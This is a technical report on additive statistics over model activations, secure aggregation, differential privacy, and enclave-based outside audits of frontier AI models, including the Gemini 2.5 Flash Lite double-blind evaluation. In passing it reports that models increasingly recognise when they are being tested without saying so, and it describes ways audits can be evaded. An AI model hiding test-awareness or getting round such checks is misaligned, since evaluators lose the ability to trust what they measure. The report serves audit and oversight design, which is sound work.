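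Real text needs a larger sample, because tokens from the same document are not independent. If each document has 1,000 tokens, and the quantity being averaged has a correlation of 0.01 between tokens in the same document, 100 million tokens give the same precision as about 9 million independent ones. The error in the worst direction would then be roughly 6%. Heavy tails would increase it further. Taking short passages from many documents gives a better estimate than taking the same number of tokens from a few long ones.

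Measuring rare events takes far more text. Gao and colleagues measured how often latents were active on a sample of 15 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in 10 million has a 22% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size. Estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes around 100 occurrences, or about a billion tokens.

SAEs also need more text as they grow. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train SAEs on GPT-4 increased roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so a dictionary ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as much text. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens are enough for useful SAEs on smaller models, but a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. A covariance can take much less compute than an SAE, mainly because it needs less text.

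Repeated passes over a small sample also take little compute. The activations of 100,000 labelled tokens take up only 1.4 gigabytes, so an analyst can save them and train a logistic probe for hundreds of rounds without running the model again. A least-squares probe needs only one pass, but with a sample this small that advantage matters very little unless the data is split between parties.

### Gradients cost more

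Computing gradients for all the weights takes a forward and a backward pass, or about three times the compute of a forward pass alone. The backward pass also needs memory for intermediate results from every layer. Inference servers run only forward passes, so an analyst can't reuse Goodfire's system as is.

Gradients also take up a lot of storage. A document with thousands of tokens will probably use nearly all of Kimi K2's experts, so its gradient takes up about 4 terabytes. Keeping separate gradients for 1,000 documents would take 4 petabytes, but their sum would take only 4 terabytes.

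K-FAC doesn't store these gradients because it needs only two vectors per token for each weight matrix. For one of Kimi K2's expert matrices, which has 14.7 million weights, the two vectors contain 9,216 numbers in total. The Jacobian lens also has small totals, but fitting it on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens would take as much computation as running Kimi K2's backward pass over 0.9 billion tokens.

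The table gives the main cost for each kind of computation on a model of Kimi K2's size.

| Computation | Main cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or covariance at one layer | Running the model | The matrix takes 0.2 gigabytes and adds 0.16% to the forward pass |
| Frequency of a rare event | Running the model | An event on one token in 10 million needs about a billion tokens |
| Logistic probe on a small sample | Running the model | Saved activations make further rounds cheap |
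| SAE with 131,072 latents, in one data centre | Running the model | Training adds 3 to 17% to the forward pass |
| The same SAE, trained across distant sites | Synchronisation | Each step needs a 7.5-gigabyte gradient |
| Many SAEs trained at different times | Storage, or running the model again | Saved activations take 33 terabytes per layer for 3 billion tokens |
| EK-FAC | Two passes over the data | Each pass runs the model forwards and backwards |
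| Influence scores for individual documents | A new pass for each query | Saved gradients would take about 4 terabytes per document |
| Comparison of all pairs among 3 billion activations | The comparisons themselves | They take about 330 times as many operations as running the model |

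## Adding across parties that do not share data

Additivity saves storage and network traffic for an organisation that holds all its own data. It is also useful when several organisations hold text that they are not allowed to share with each other. Each can compute a total for its own text, and a cryptographic protocol can add the totals without revealing any of them.

### The model and the data must meet

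A party can contribute to a sum only if it can compute $\phi(x)$ for its own examples. A word count requires only the text, but an activation or a gradient also requires the model. In that case, either each data holder must have a copy of the model or the model's owner must see the data.

Open weights meet this condition. Several hospitals could each download Kimi K2 Thinking, run it on their own records and send second-moment totals, though each would need hardware that can hold 500 gigabytes of weights. Cloud companies that host the same model for different customers also meet it, since they compute the activations anyway. Organisations that train a model together through federated learning meet it too, because each receives the current weights each round and can compute gradients and curvature totals for its own documents.

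A developer with secret weights and a regulator with secret test questions do not meet the condition, because neither can compute any term of the sum without the other's secret. Either one of them has to show its secret to the other, or both have to trust a system, such as a secure enclave, to run the model on the questions.

The parties also have to run the same version of the model. If one cloud company has fine-tuned its copy, a direction in that copy's activations may no longer represent the same thing as in the other copies, and the pooled covariance would not describe the activations of any single model.

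### Hiding numbers behind masks

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the parties' numbers but not the numbers themselves. Suppose parties A, B and C hold 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one party adds and the other subtracts. The masks are 100 for A and B, 40 for A and C, and 25 for B and C. The parties send

$$5 + 100 + 40 = 145, \qquad 7 - 100 + 25 = -68, \qquad 9 - 40 - 25 = -56.$$

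Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the messages add up to 21, the correct total.

With ordinary numbers, a message still reveals a little about its sender's value. If masks never exceed 100, a message of 204 would mean A holds at least 4. Real protocols therefore use whole numbers that wrap around at some limit. With a limit of 1,000, the messages become 145, 932 and 944, which add up to 2,021, or 21 after wrapping. If the masks are uniformly random over the whole range, the messages reveal nothing except their sum. The parties first have to scale activations and round them to whole numbers, and the limit has to exceed the largest possible total.

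*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea into a protocol for training models on phones. Each phone computes a gradient on its own messages, and the server needs only the sum. A single phone's gradient can reveal which words its owner typed, because some weights get a nonzero gradient only when a particular word occurs. Similarly, an unmasked SAE gradient would show which latents were active on a party's text.

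### When a party drops out

Phones lose their connections, and when a message is missing, the masks it would have cancelled stay in the sum. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server gets $145 - 68 = 77$ instead of 12. The server needs C's masks, 40 and 25, to remove the extra 65.

Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing. Before sending its masked number, each party splits the key to its masks into pieces and gives one piece to every other party. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. If C drops out, the server collects enough pieces from the remaining parties to reconstruct C's masks. It needs pieces from more than half of the parties if it follows the rules, and from two-thirds if it might lie about who has dropped out.

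This repair can expose the number of a party that was only slow. Suppose C's message of $-56$ arrives after the server has reconstructed the masks. The server can then add back 65 and read C's secret number, 9. To prevent this, each party also adds a private mask. If C's private mask is 30, C sends $-26$, and adding back 65 gives only 39. For each party, the server may ask the others for pieces of either the pairwise key or the private mask, and honest parties never supply both.

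Dropouts slow the server considerably, because it has to regenerate a mask for every pair that includes a missing party. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) tested 500 clients with 100,000 numbers each. The server took about 2 seconds with no dropouts, 62 seconds when 10% of clients dropped out, and 143 seconds when 30% did.

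Masking adds little communication when a few organisations send large totals, because the parties can exchange short random seeds and expand them into masks. At a width of 7,168, a second-moment matrix has 25.7 million distinct entries, or 103 megabytes at 32 bits each. With ten parties, each entry needs four extra bits so that the sum does not wrap around, which raises each message to about 116 megabytes.

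Having few parties is a bigger problem for privacy. If A and B learn that the total is 21, they can combine their inputs and subtract them from the total to find that C holds 9. With only two parties, publishing the total reveals each party's input to the other, however good the cryptography is.

### Sums and rounds in two draft internet protocols

Two draft internet documents, one from a research group and one from a standards body, distinguish one-pass sums from repeated sums much as this report does. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography, and *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies the messages that clients and servers exchange.

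Neither document was final in late October 2026. In July, *Research Group Status*, a set of slides from the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), listed the cryptography document as in the group's last call for comments, and another draft followed in August. The working group behind the messaging protocol had agreed on the protocol's text, but publication still depended on revisions and on another document that the text refers to.

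In these protocols, clients don't exchange masks with each other. Each splits its number into random shares for two or more servers. With a limit of 1,000, the three parties could split their numbers like this:

| Party | Number | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 312 | 693 |
| B | 7 | 551 | 456 |
| C | 9 | 730 | 279 |
| Total after wrapping | 21 | 593 | 428 |

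Each server adds up its column, and the two totals sum to 1,021, which wraps to 21. A client that disappears before sending its shares doesn't corrupt the result, since it leaves no mask behind. In exchange, clients have to trust that at least one server is honest and doesn't pool its shares with the others.

Barnes and colleagues note that this works for any function that is a sum of some encoding of each measurement. Their examples include means, standard deviations, histograms, linear regression and estimates of the median, all of which are additive statistics with a finishing step. Prio3, the scheme for computing them, takes one pass and checks that each client's input has the right form.

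Their other scheme, Poplar1, finds heavy hitters, meaning strings that at least $T$ clients hold. An auditor might use it to find prompts that many users send. In each round, Poplar1 counts how many strings begin with each of a few candidate prefixes, then extends only the common prefixes for the next round. A single histogram of all possible strings would be too large, since even 64-bit strings would need $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ slots.

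Suppose five clients hold 101, 101, 101, 110 and 010, and the threshold $T$ is 2. In round one, four strings begin with 1 and one begins with 0, which is below the threshold, so the search continues only from 1. In round two, three strings begin with 10 and one with 11, so it continues only from 10. Round three finds 101 three times and 100 never. Each round needs only the sums of the clients' counts.

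The extra rounds also reveal more than the answer. Here, the servers and the analyst learn that one client's string begins with 0 and another's with 11, although neither string is common. Barnes and colleagues warn that a dishonest analyst working with one server can steer the search towards uncommon strings, and they recommend adding noise to any such search.

The protocol by Geoghegan and colleagues aggregates each client's report at most once, according to its change log. That is enough for Prio3. A full Poplar1 search reuses each string at every level, so under this rule clients would apparently need to send new reports for each round.

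### Why an exact total is not private

Secure aggregation controls who sees the inputs, but the total can still reveal them. If A, B and C publish a total of 21, and A and B publish a total of 12 after C withdraws, anyone can subtract to find that C's value was 9. If a group has only one member, its total is that member's value.

The same subtraction works on second-moment totals. If two totals differ by one activation $x$, their difference is $xx^\top$, which determines $x$ except for its sign. Anyone with the model can then test guesses about the text by running them through the model and comparing the activations.

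A minimum group size offers little protection, as in the attack on Clio, because someone who controls 999 members of a group of 1,000 can subtract their inputs from the total to find the remaining member's. Barnes and colleagues suggest making such an attack harder by authenticating clients and limiting how often they report.

Differential privacy, the guarantee that Urania gives, limits such leaks. A randomised method $\mathcal{M}$ has this property with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's data, and any set $S$ of outputs,

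$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, one person's participation makes no outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. That allowance can be an obstacle. *Retraction for Symmetric Matrix Perturbation for Differentially-Private Principal Component Analysis, ICASSP 2016* (2017) reports that some fields have policies, often driven by lawyers, that don't accept any "failure probability".

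Secure aggregation reduces the noise that each party must add for differential privacy. Without it, a party that trusts nobody has to add enough noise to protect its own message. If a million people each do this, the noise in the total has a standard deviation 1,000 times as large as necessary to protect the total. With secure aggregation, each person can add noise with a thousandth of the standard deviation, because nobody sees an individual message. If some parties might leave out their noise or subtract it later, the others have to add slightly more.

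### How much noise a covariance needs

*Analyze Gauss* (Dwork, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) studies private PCA for data in which each person contributes one vector of limited length. The method adds independent Gaussian noise to the entries on and above the diagonal of the summed second-moment matrix, and copies the noise to the matching entries below the diagonal. The standard formula for Gaussian noise gives the amount needed at the width of Kimi K2.

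Let a million people each contribute one activation, shortened to length $R$ if it is longer. Adding one person changes the total by $xx^\top$. The squares of that matrix's entries add up to $\|x\|^4$, so the size of the change is at most $R^2$. For $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, each entry of the total needs noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{R^2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} \approx 5.3\,R^2.$$

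Dividing by a million people leaves $5.3 \times 10^{-6} R^2$ per entry. The individual errors are tiny, but there are 51 million of them, and together they can create a large false variance in some direction. The spectral norm measures the worst case over all directions. For a symmetric random matrix of width $d$, it is about $2\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and *Re-Analyze Gauss* (2022) derives a bound that also grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Here it comes to

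$$2 \times 5.3 \times 10^{-6} R^2 \times \sqrt{7168} \approx 9 \times 10^{-4} R^2.$$

The eigenvalues of the true second-moment matrix add up to the average squared length of the activations, which is at most $R^2$. The average eigenvalue is therefore at most $R^2/7168$, or $1.4 \times 10^{-4} R^2$, and the noise is more than six times as large.

The noise hides all but the strong directions. A direction that accounts for 1% of the total squared length stands far above the noise, but one that accounts for 0.03%, still twice the average, can't be distinguished from it. The noisy matrix will also have negative eigenvalues, so an analyst can't simply invert it to fit a least-squares probe or take its square root to run LEACE. Keeping only the eigenvalues above the noise level fixes this without weakening the privacy guarantee, but it discards the weaker directions.

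A better algorithm wouldn't remove the problem in general. *New Lower Bounds for Private Estimation and a Generalized Fingerprinting Lemma* (2022) proves that estimating a Gaussian covariance privately, with relative error $\alpha$ in the worst direction, requires data from at least on the order of $d^{1.5}/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ people. At a width of 7,168, with a 10% error and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 6 million people, ignoring constants. The Gaussian method above would need about 64 million for data that varies equally in all directions.

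The noise grows with the square of $R$, which the analyst chooses. In the earlier example of a document whose first activation has length 100 while the others have length 1, setting $R = 100$ would make the noise 10,000 times larger than setting $R = 1$. Leaving out the first few tokens is therefore even more useful here than in an ordinary covariance. People with long documents can each contribute the average of $xx^\top$ over all their tokens instead of picking a single token, and each person still changes the total by at most $R^2$.

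### Known directions need less noise

The spectral norm is large because it is a maximum over all directions. Suppose an auditor already has a direction $v$ for deception, from a probe fitted on public text, and wants only the average of $(v \cdot x)^2$ over the private data. The noise in that single number is $5.3 \times 10^{-6} R^2$, about 4% of the average eigenvalue. With data from a million people, the auditor can measure activity along a known direction quite accurately, but can't discover a direction of ordinary strength.

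Means also need much less noise than covariances, because they have $d$ entries instead of $d^2$. The noise in the mean activation over a million people has a length of about $0.0004R$. But if only 1,000 of them belong to the group of interest, the noise in that group's mean has a length of $0.45R$, and a difference of means works only for concepts with a very strong direction.

### Privacy loss over many rounds

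Each further noisy total reveals a little more about the same people. If an analysis with parameter $\varepsilon$ runs ten times on the same data, adding up the losses gives $10\varepsilon$. A tighter calculation is possible for Gaussian noise. Suppose one person can change each of $T$ totals by at most $\Delta$. The totals can be joined into one long vector, which that person can change by at most $\sqrt{T}\,\Delta$. To keep the same guarantee as for a single total, the noise in each total has to be $\sqrt{T}$ times as large. This also holds when later totals depend on earlier noisy results.

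The factor is 1.4 for two passes, 4.5 for 20 rounds of k-means, and 32 for 1,000 rounds of training a logistic probe on the full dataset.

Using more rounds can require less noise overall, because each round may release much less. In each round, the power method for the top eigenvector sends $\sum x\,(w \cdot x)$, which has $d$ entries, instead of the full matrix. If activations spread over many directions, $w \cdot x$ is usually near $R/\sqrt{d}$. Capping it at ten times that value limits each person's effect to $0.12R^2$. Ten such rounds would then need only a little over a third of the noise that releasing the full matrix would add to the same product. The cap distorts the result if the data is concentrated along $w$, but a direction that strong can still be found in the noisy full matrix.

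Noisy gradient training, often called DP-SGD, applies the same idea to model training. In every step, the parties compute each person's gradient separately and shorten it to length $C$ if it is longer. They then sum the gradients, add Gaussian noise and update the weights. They have to shorten the gradients before summing them, because they can't limit one person's influence afterwards. For fixed weights, the total is still an additive statistic, so secure aggregation can compute it.

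The noise is severe for SAEs because they have so many weights. Suppose the GPT-2 Small SAE with 19 million weights is trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, where each token comes from a different person and each person appears in only one batch, so privacy loss doesn't build up over rounds. For $\varepsilon$ of about 1, the noise added in each step is about $23{,}000C$ long. The gradient total can't be longer than $4{,}096C$, even if every token's gradient points in the same direction.

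Training is still possible with noise of this size, because the noise points in random directions and partly averages out over many steps. It would affect rare latents most. A latent that is active on 0.2% of tokens gets gradients from about 8 tokens per batch, which add up to at most $8C$, while the noise on its 768 encoder weights has a length of about $147C$. Larger batches would help, because the noise in the total stays the same as more people are added. Training on public text and using private data only to count how often each latent is active would avoid the noisy training, but the dictionary would lack concepts that occur only in the private data.

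Secure aggregation without noise is much easier to combine with SAE training. The parties would start from the same weights and add up their masked gradients at each step, so they wouldn't need to match separately trained dictionaries. TopK suits this better than BatchTopK, because BatchTopK uses a cut-off that is shared across the batch and isn't a sum. But the server would still receive the exact total for every batch, and each total could reveal something about the people whose data is in that batch.

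### False inputs

Hiding the inputs also makes it harder to catch a party that submits a false one. If C adds 1,000 to its message, the total becomes 1,021, and the server can't tell which party changed it. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any false parameters under secure aggregation, because the protocol encrypts each user's update. Bonawitz and colleagues could detect a wildly wrong result and rerun the protocol with different clients, but they acknowledge that a client that only doubles its true values would be hard to detect.

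Statisticians often protect against false values by using the median. If C reports 1,000,000 instead of 9, the mean of the three numbers rises from 7 to about 333,000, while the median stays at 7. But a median can't be computed as a sum. Finding it by repeatedly counting how many values fall below a moving threshold reveals those counts, and this method is harder to apply to a covariance with 25.7 million distinct entries.

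A median has another drawback when the parties hold different kinds of text. If only one of five hospitals treats a rare disease, the model's activations on that hospital's text may legitimately differ from those on the others' text. This difference would have little effect on the median, just as an attack would. A server could instead add up inputs within small groups of parties and compare the group totals, but smaller groups give each party less privacy.

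In Prio3, each client attaches a proof that its hidden input is valid, for example that it is a whole number from 0 to 10, or that it adds exactly one to a single bar of a histogram. The servers check the proof together without seeing the input. If 10 of 1,000 clients lie about a number from 0 to 10, they can change the mean by at most 0.1.

The proof checks the form of a client's value but not whether it is true, so a client whose true value is 3 can report 8 and pass. The check also does not cover the servers. Barnes and colleagues note that a dishonest server can alter the result by changing its own total. For activations, a proof could show that a vector has length at most $R$, but not that it came from running the agreed model on real text.

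Even with a length limit, a small group can seriously manipulate a covariance. If 1% of a million people submit the same vector of length $R$, they add $0.01R^2$ to the average second moment along that direction, which is about 72 times the average eigenvalue. The invented direction could then appear among the main components found by PCA.

Limits help even less when each input is an organisation's total. The correct second-moment total for a company with a million tokens could have entries anywhere up to $10^6R^2$, so a range check would accept almost any false total. Checking each token's contribution would bound the total more tightly, but the company could still choose which text to run and leave out the conversations that matter most.

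## Audits by outside parties

Secure aggregation helps when several parties each hold some of the data. In an outside audit, a single developer often holds both the model and the records of its use, and an auditor who holds neither wants to check the developer's safety claims. The argument that additive statistics suit such audits has four premises:

1. The auditor may hold neither the weights nor the data.
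2. The developer can compute totals where the weights and data already are.
3. A total gives away little about either.
4. A total tells the auditor enough.

### Secrets on both sides

Auditors, like developers, have secrets to protect, because test questions that reach the developer may end up in its training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for the evaluator, it is hard to fully trust an evaluation's independence or its results. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark private. Some evaluators with close ties to a developer do get weights for other work, such as probing activations.

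Outside evaluators can test a model's answers without its weights. But Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need access to the model's internals, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Computing totals where the data is stored is practical when the developer is allowed to see the auditor's question. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration in which an outside evaluator submitted code, the data's owner approved it, and the code ran on the privately hosted training data. The evaluators searched for information about three commonly used biological agents. A count of the documents that match such a search is an additive statistic.

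Sums also let the auditor keep part of its question secret from the developer. If the developer releases a second-moment total $M$, the auditor can compute $v^\top M v$, the total squared activation along a direction $v$, without revealing $v$. To find $v$, the auditor might need mean activations for texts about a concept. Requesting only those means would reveal the concept, but the auditor could request means for several hundred concepts and use only one. The auditor can't hide its test prompts this way, because the developer can't run its model on prompts it isn't allowed to see.

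### What a total gives away about the model

A second-moment matrix has one row for each dimension of the activations, so its shape reveals the model's width. A matrix for every layer also reveals the number of layers. A standard dense transformer has about $12d^2$ weights per layer, where $d$ is the width, so 61 matrices of width 7,168 would suggest a model with about 38 billion weights. Kimi K2 Thinking has those dimensions but a trillion weights, and the estimate would miss most of them because the matrices don't show how many experts each layer has. The matrices might still show whether a company built its model on someone else's, if fine-tuning changes the pattern of activations only slightly. Developers may object to revealing even a model's basic dimensions. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published by the enclave company Tinfoil,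 points out that the size of the weights can itself be highly sensitive.

Some totals give away the weights themselves. Take a layer that computes $s = Wa$ from an input $a$. If the developer releases the totals of $sa^\top$ and $aa^\top$, the auditor can calculate

$$W = \Bigl(\sum sa^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum aa^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

For example, if the layer has a single weight of 3 and the inputs are 1 and 2, the outputs are 3 and 6. The inputs times the outputs add up to 15 and the squared inputs add up to 5, so dividing the first total by the second gives the weight, 3. A full matrix can also be recovered exactly, apart from rounding, if the inputs cover every direction. Averaging over a billion tokens doesn't hide the weights, because the same weights apply to every token. A developer therefore has to check which function the shards are adding up, and can't judge a release by its size or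 the number of examples it covers.

### Following a lead

Whether a total is enough for an audit depends on what the auditor already knows. One count or mean may be enough to measure a known behaviour. But an auditor can't identify sparse directions from covariances, which a rare behaviour hardly changes.

An exploratory audit also needs new queries after each answer. If the Jacobian lens shows the word *reward* on unrelated questions, the auditor would want to know which prompts produce it, which training documents strengthened it, and whether removing the corresponding direction changes the model's behaviour. Each answer might come from a sum over data, but the auditor could not have specified all the functions to be summed at the start.

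The developer would have to approve every new function, which could take longer than computing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports the timing of a small 2024 trial that used GPT-2 and five rows of test data. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, including just over one minute for transfer and computation. At that rate, 20 successive questions would take more than nine hours, with only 24 minutes spent on transfer and computation.

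The argument also assumes that the developer reports the true total. Suppose three shards contain 2, 3 and 40 incidents of some dangerous behaviour, and the developer leaves out the third. The total is then 5, and the auditor can't tell from it that a shard is missing. Even if the auditor knows there should be three shards, the developer can count the first one twice in place of the third and report 7.

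### Running any agreed computation in an enclave

With a secure enclave, the auditor doesn't need to trust the developer's arithmetic. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies prompts or code, and the hardware runs a program both have approved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the machine's operator never has. On systems with several GPUs, it also encrypts the traffic between them.

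An enclave permits computations that a single released total can't support, because the program can be anything that fits on the machines. It can cluster conversations, train an SAE for thousands of rounds, or compare every pair of examples in a small dataset. It could also base each query on the previous answer without sending anything out, as long as both parties approved the rule for choosing queries.

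Zero-knowledge proofs can show by mathematics alone that someone ran a computation correctly, without revealing its inputs. However, they are far slower than enclaves, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains.

### How attestation works

Attestation is how an enclave proves which software it is running. The chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, burns in secret numbers from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

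As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the auditor and the developer each make three checks before sending anything secret:

- The signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The report includes a random number that the checker has just supplied, so the operator can't be replaying an old report.
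- The hashes match those of the software that the checker approved.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The parties use this key to set up an encrypted connection, so they know their data is going to the enclave they checked.

A hash is useful only if the auditor knows what software it stands for. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and get an identical file with an identical hash. The software must also have no back door, such as remote login, that would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed the report. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, enclaves also disable debugging tools so that nobody can monitor or alter the program from outside.

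All of this depends on the chip, and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also cites known technical weaknesses: side channels, which leak information through things like timing, active attacks, and memory aliasing. Its prototype includes the enclave's software image in the signed measurements, so that clients can reject a version found to have a flaw.

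### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In August 2026, Google reported the first use of an enclave to test a proprietary frontier-class model on another organisation's secret questions. AVERI, an institute that studies and conducts AI audits, ran one evaluation with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. Both evaluations used PySyft, the nonprofit OpenMined's software, to manage approvals.

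The procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues set out has these steps:

1. The model owner and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave. The host gains only one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party requests the signed hashes and checks them.
3. If necessary, each party uploads a fake version of its model or benchmark, so the other can write code that works with it.
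4. Each party uploads its real assets and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
5. Each party reviews the other's visible code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the parties chose in advance.

The blacked-out code could secretly copy the prompts out of the enclave, so a tool also checks that this code calls only functions from an approved list. The list includes ordinary operations such as adding two arrays, and none of its functions can use the network. The evaluator can then approve the code without learning how the model works.

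AVERI's test used MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before, on topics including cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The stated overhead of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from timings of this test. The test mainly required people's time, for legal agreements and code review.

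The general design sends only aggregate metrics out of the enclave, but in this test the model's answers left in encrypted form, and AVERI staff decrypted and graded them. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) states that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with mostly qualitative findings and that nobody published a safety score. The public therefore can't judge the model from this test, only the testing method.

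The test also fell short of the design in ways that required AVERI to trust Google. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google was the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the verification process, which is much weaker than using an independent host. The team plans to address these problems and extend the method to clusters of many machines.

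### Access to the model's internals

AVERI saw Gemini's answers but not its activations. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that would also give auditors limited access to a model's internals. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it as a harness inside an enclave that lets an auditor capture activations, steer the model's representations, analyse which experts process which tokens, and compute input gradients. Separate controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave.

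*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* presents a similar architecture, with a standard interface that exposes analytical signals but not the weights. According to its analysis, the enclave technology is ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the interface.

Pour Demain tested the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using Tinfoil's enclaves and eight H200 GPUs. It captured activations with vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Turning on the enclave's protection slowed the work by 33 to 38%. The lower figure is for GLM-5.1, and the higher one comes from a separate set of timings:

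| Setup | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Serving without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| The same, with activation capture | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Most of the slowdown comes from how the capture tool, vLLM-Lens, runs. A serving program normally records the GPU instructions for producing one token, then replays them with a single command from the CPU. vLLM-Lens copies activations with Python code that a replay would skip, so it turns recording off. The CPU then sends hundreds of commands per token, and the enclave encrypts this traffic. With recording on and no capture, protection slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%.

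The percentages understate the total slowdown because they compare protected and unprotected runs in the same mode. In the timings above, turning off the recording made the work 3.6 times slower even without protection. Capturing activations under protection took 4.9 times as long as ordinary unprotected serving.

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording for every layer except those under study. If the audit collects an additive statistic, those layers might keep the recording too. For example, updating a second-moment total in GPU memory is a fixed operation, so the serving program could in principle record and replay it with everything else. Only the finished matrix would have to cross the encrypted link to the CPU. Nobody appears to have tested this in an enclave.

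The capture tool can handle larger models. *vLLM-Lens* reports a full evaluation of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 that took under four and a half minutes on four machines. The tool currently works only with the residual stream, which is enough for means, covariances, probes and SAEs, but K-FAC would also need gradients at each weight matrix.

### Deciding what may leave

An enclave can run any agreed program, but the developer still has to approve the output. Approval is easier for an additive statistic because its size is fixed in advance. A developer could approve a 7,168 by 7,168 matrix, summed over at least a million tokens, before anyone runs the program.

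Other outputs are harder to approve in advance. Top activating passages and cluster descriptions can expose private text, so someone may have to read them before they are released. A reviewer would also struggle to tell whether the 1.9 billion weights of an SAE with 131,072 latents contain hidden information. It would be simpler to train the SAE inside the enclave and release only half a megabyte of data showing how often each latent was active.

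Fixing the size of the output limits theft of the model's weights but doesn't prevent it. A dishonest auditor could submit a function that ignores the text and returns a block of the weights. The distinct entries of the matrix above take up 103 megabytes, so about 4,900 such releases could carry all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2's weights. The developer therefore has to review the function as well as the size of its output.

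A workable rule might specify the allowed functions, a minimum number of examples and a maximum number of releases from overlapping data. Limiting releases makes it harder to isolate one document by subtracting one total from another. If the data is personal, the rule could also require differential privacy. The enclave itself can add the noise, once, to the final total.

Additivity also lets separate enclaves work without communicating until the end. If the law prevents two hospitals in different countries from moving their records abroad, each can run the same model in a local enclave and return its part of the total.

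### Data that never reaches the enclave

Attestation shows which code ran. If that code also hashes its inputs, the attestation report can show exactly which files the code read. The report can't show that the developer supplied all the relevant files, or that the weights are the ones its customers use.

The weights are easier to check. If the developer also served its customers from attested enclaves, an auditor could compare the hash of the deployed weights with the hash of the audited ones. Without this comparison, the developer could submit a safer version of the model for testing than the one it deploys.

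Checking that the data is complete requires a record that the developer doesn't control. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on the data centre's network that capture evidence of what the computers do. The verifier receives only signed hashes of this evidence, and the developer keeps the originals. Later, the verifier can pick random items and require the developer to put them into a secure environment for examination. The developer can't substitute other data, because the hashes wouldn't match.

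If the developer has left a share $q$ of the recorded items out of the audited total, a check of $k$ random items finds at least one omission with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If 1% of the items are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an omission, but if only 0.01% are missing, the chance falls to 3%. Random checks can therefore deter large omissions, but a developer that hides a few of the worst conversations would probably escape notice.

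People who supply the data could help check that it was all included. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system that logs each submission outside the enclave and keeps an audit log that nobody can alter undetected. If applicants could search that log, each could confirm that it included their own proposal. Chatbot users could do the same for their conversations, though probably few would.

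Additive statistics are also easier to check after they have been computed. A verifier can recompute the total for one sampled shard and compare it with the total the developer reported for that shard. To check one shard's contribution to SAE training, the verifier would also need the SAE's weights at every step that used the shard.

### What the proposed access levels permit

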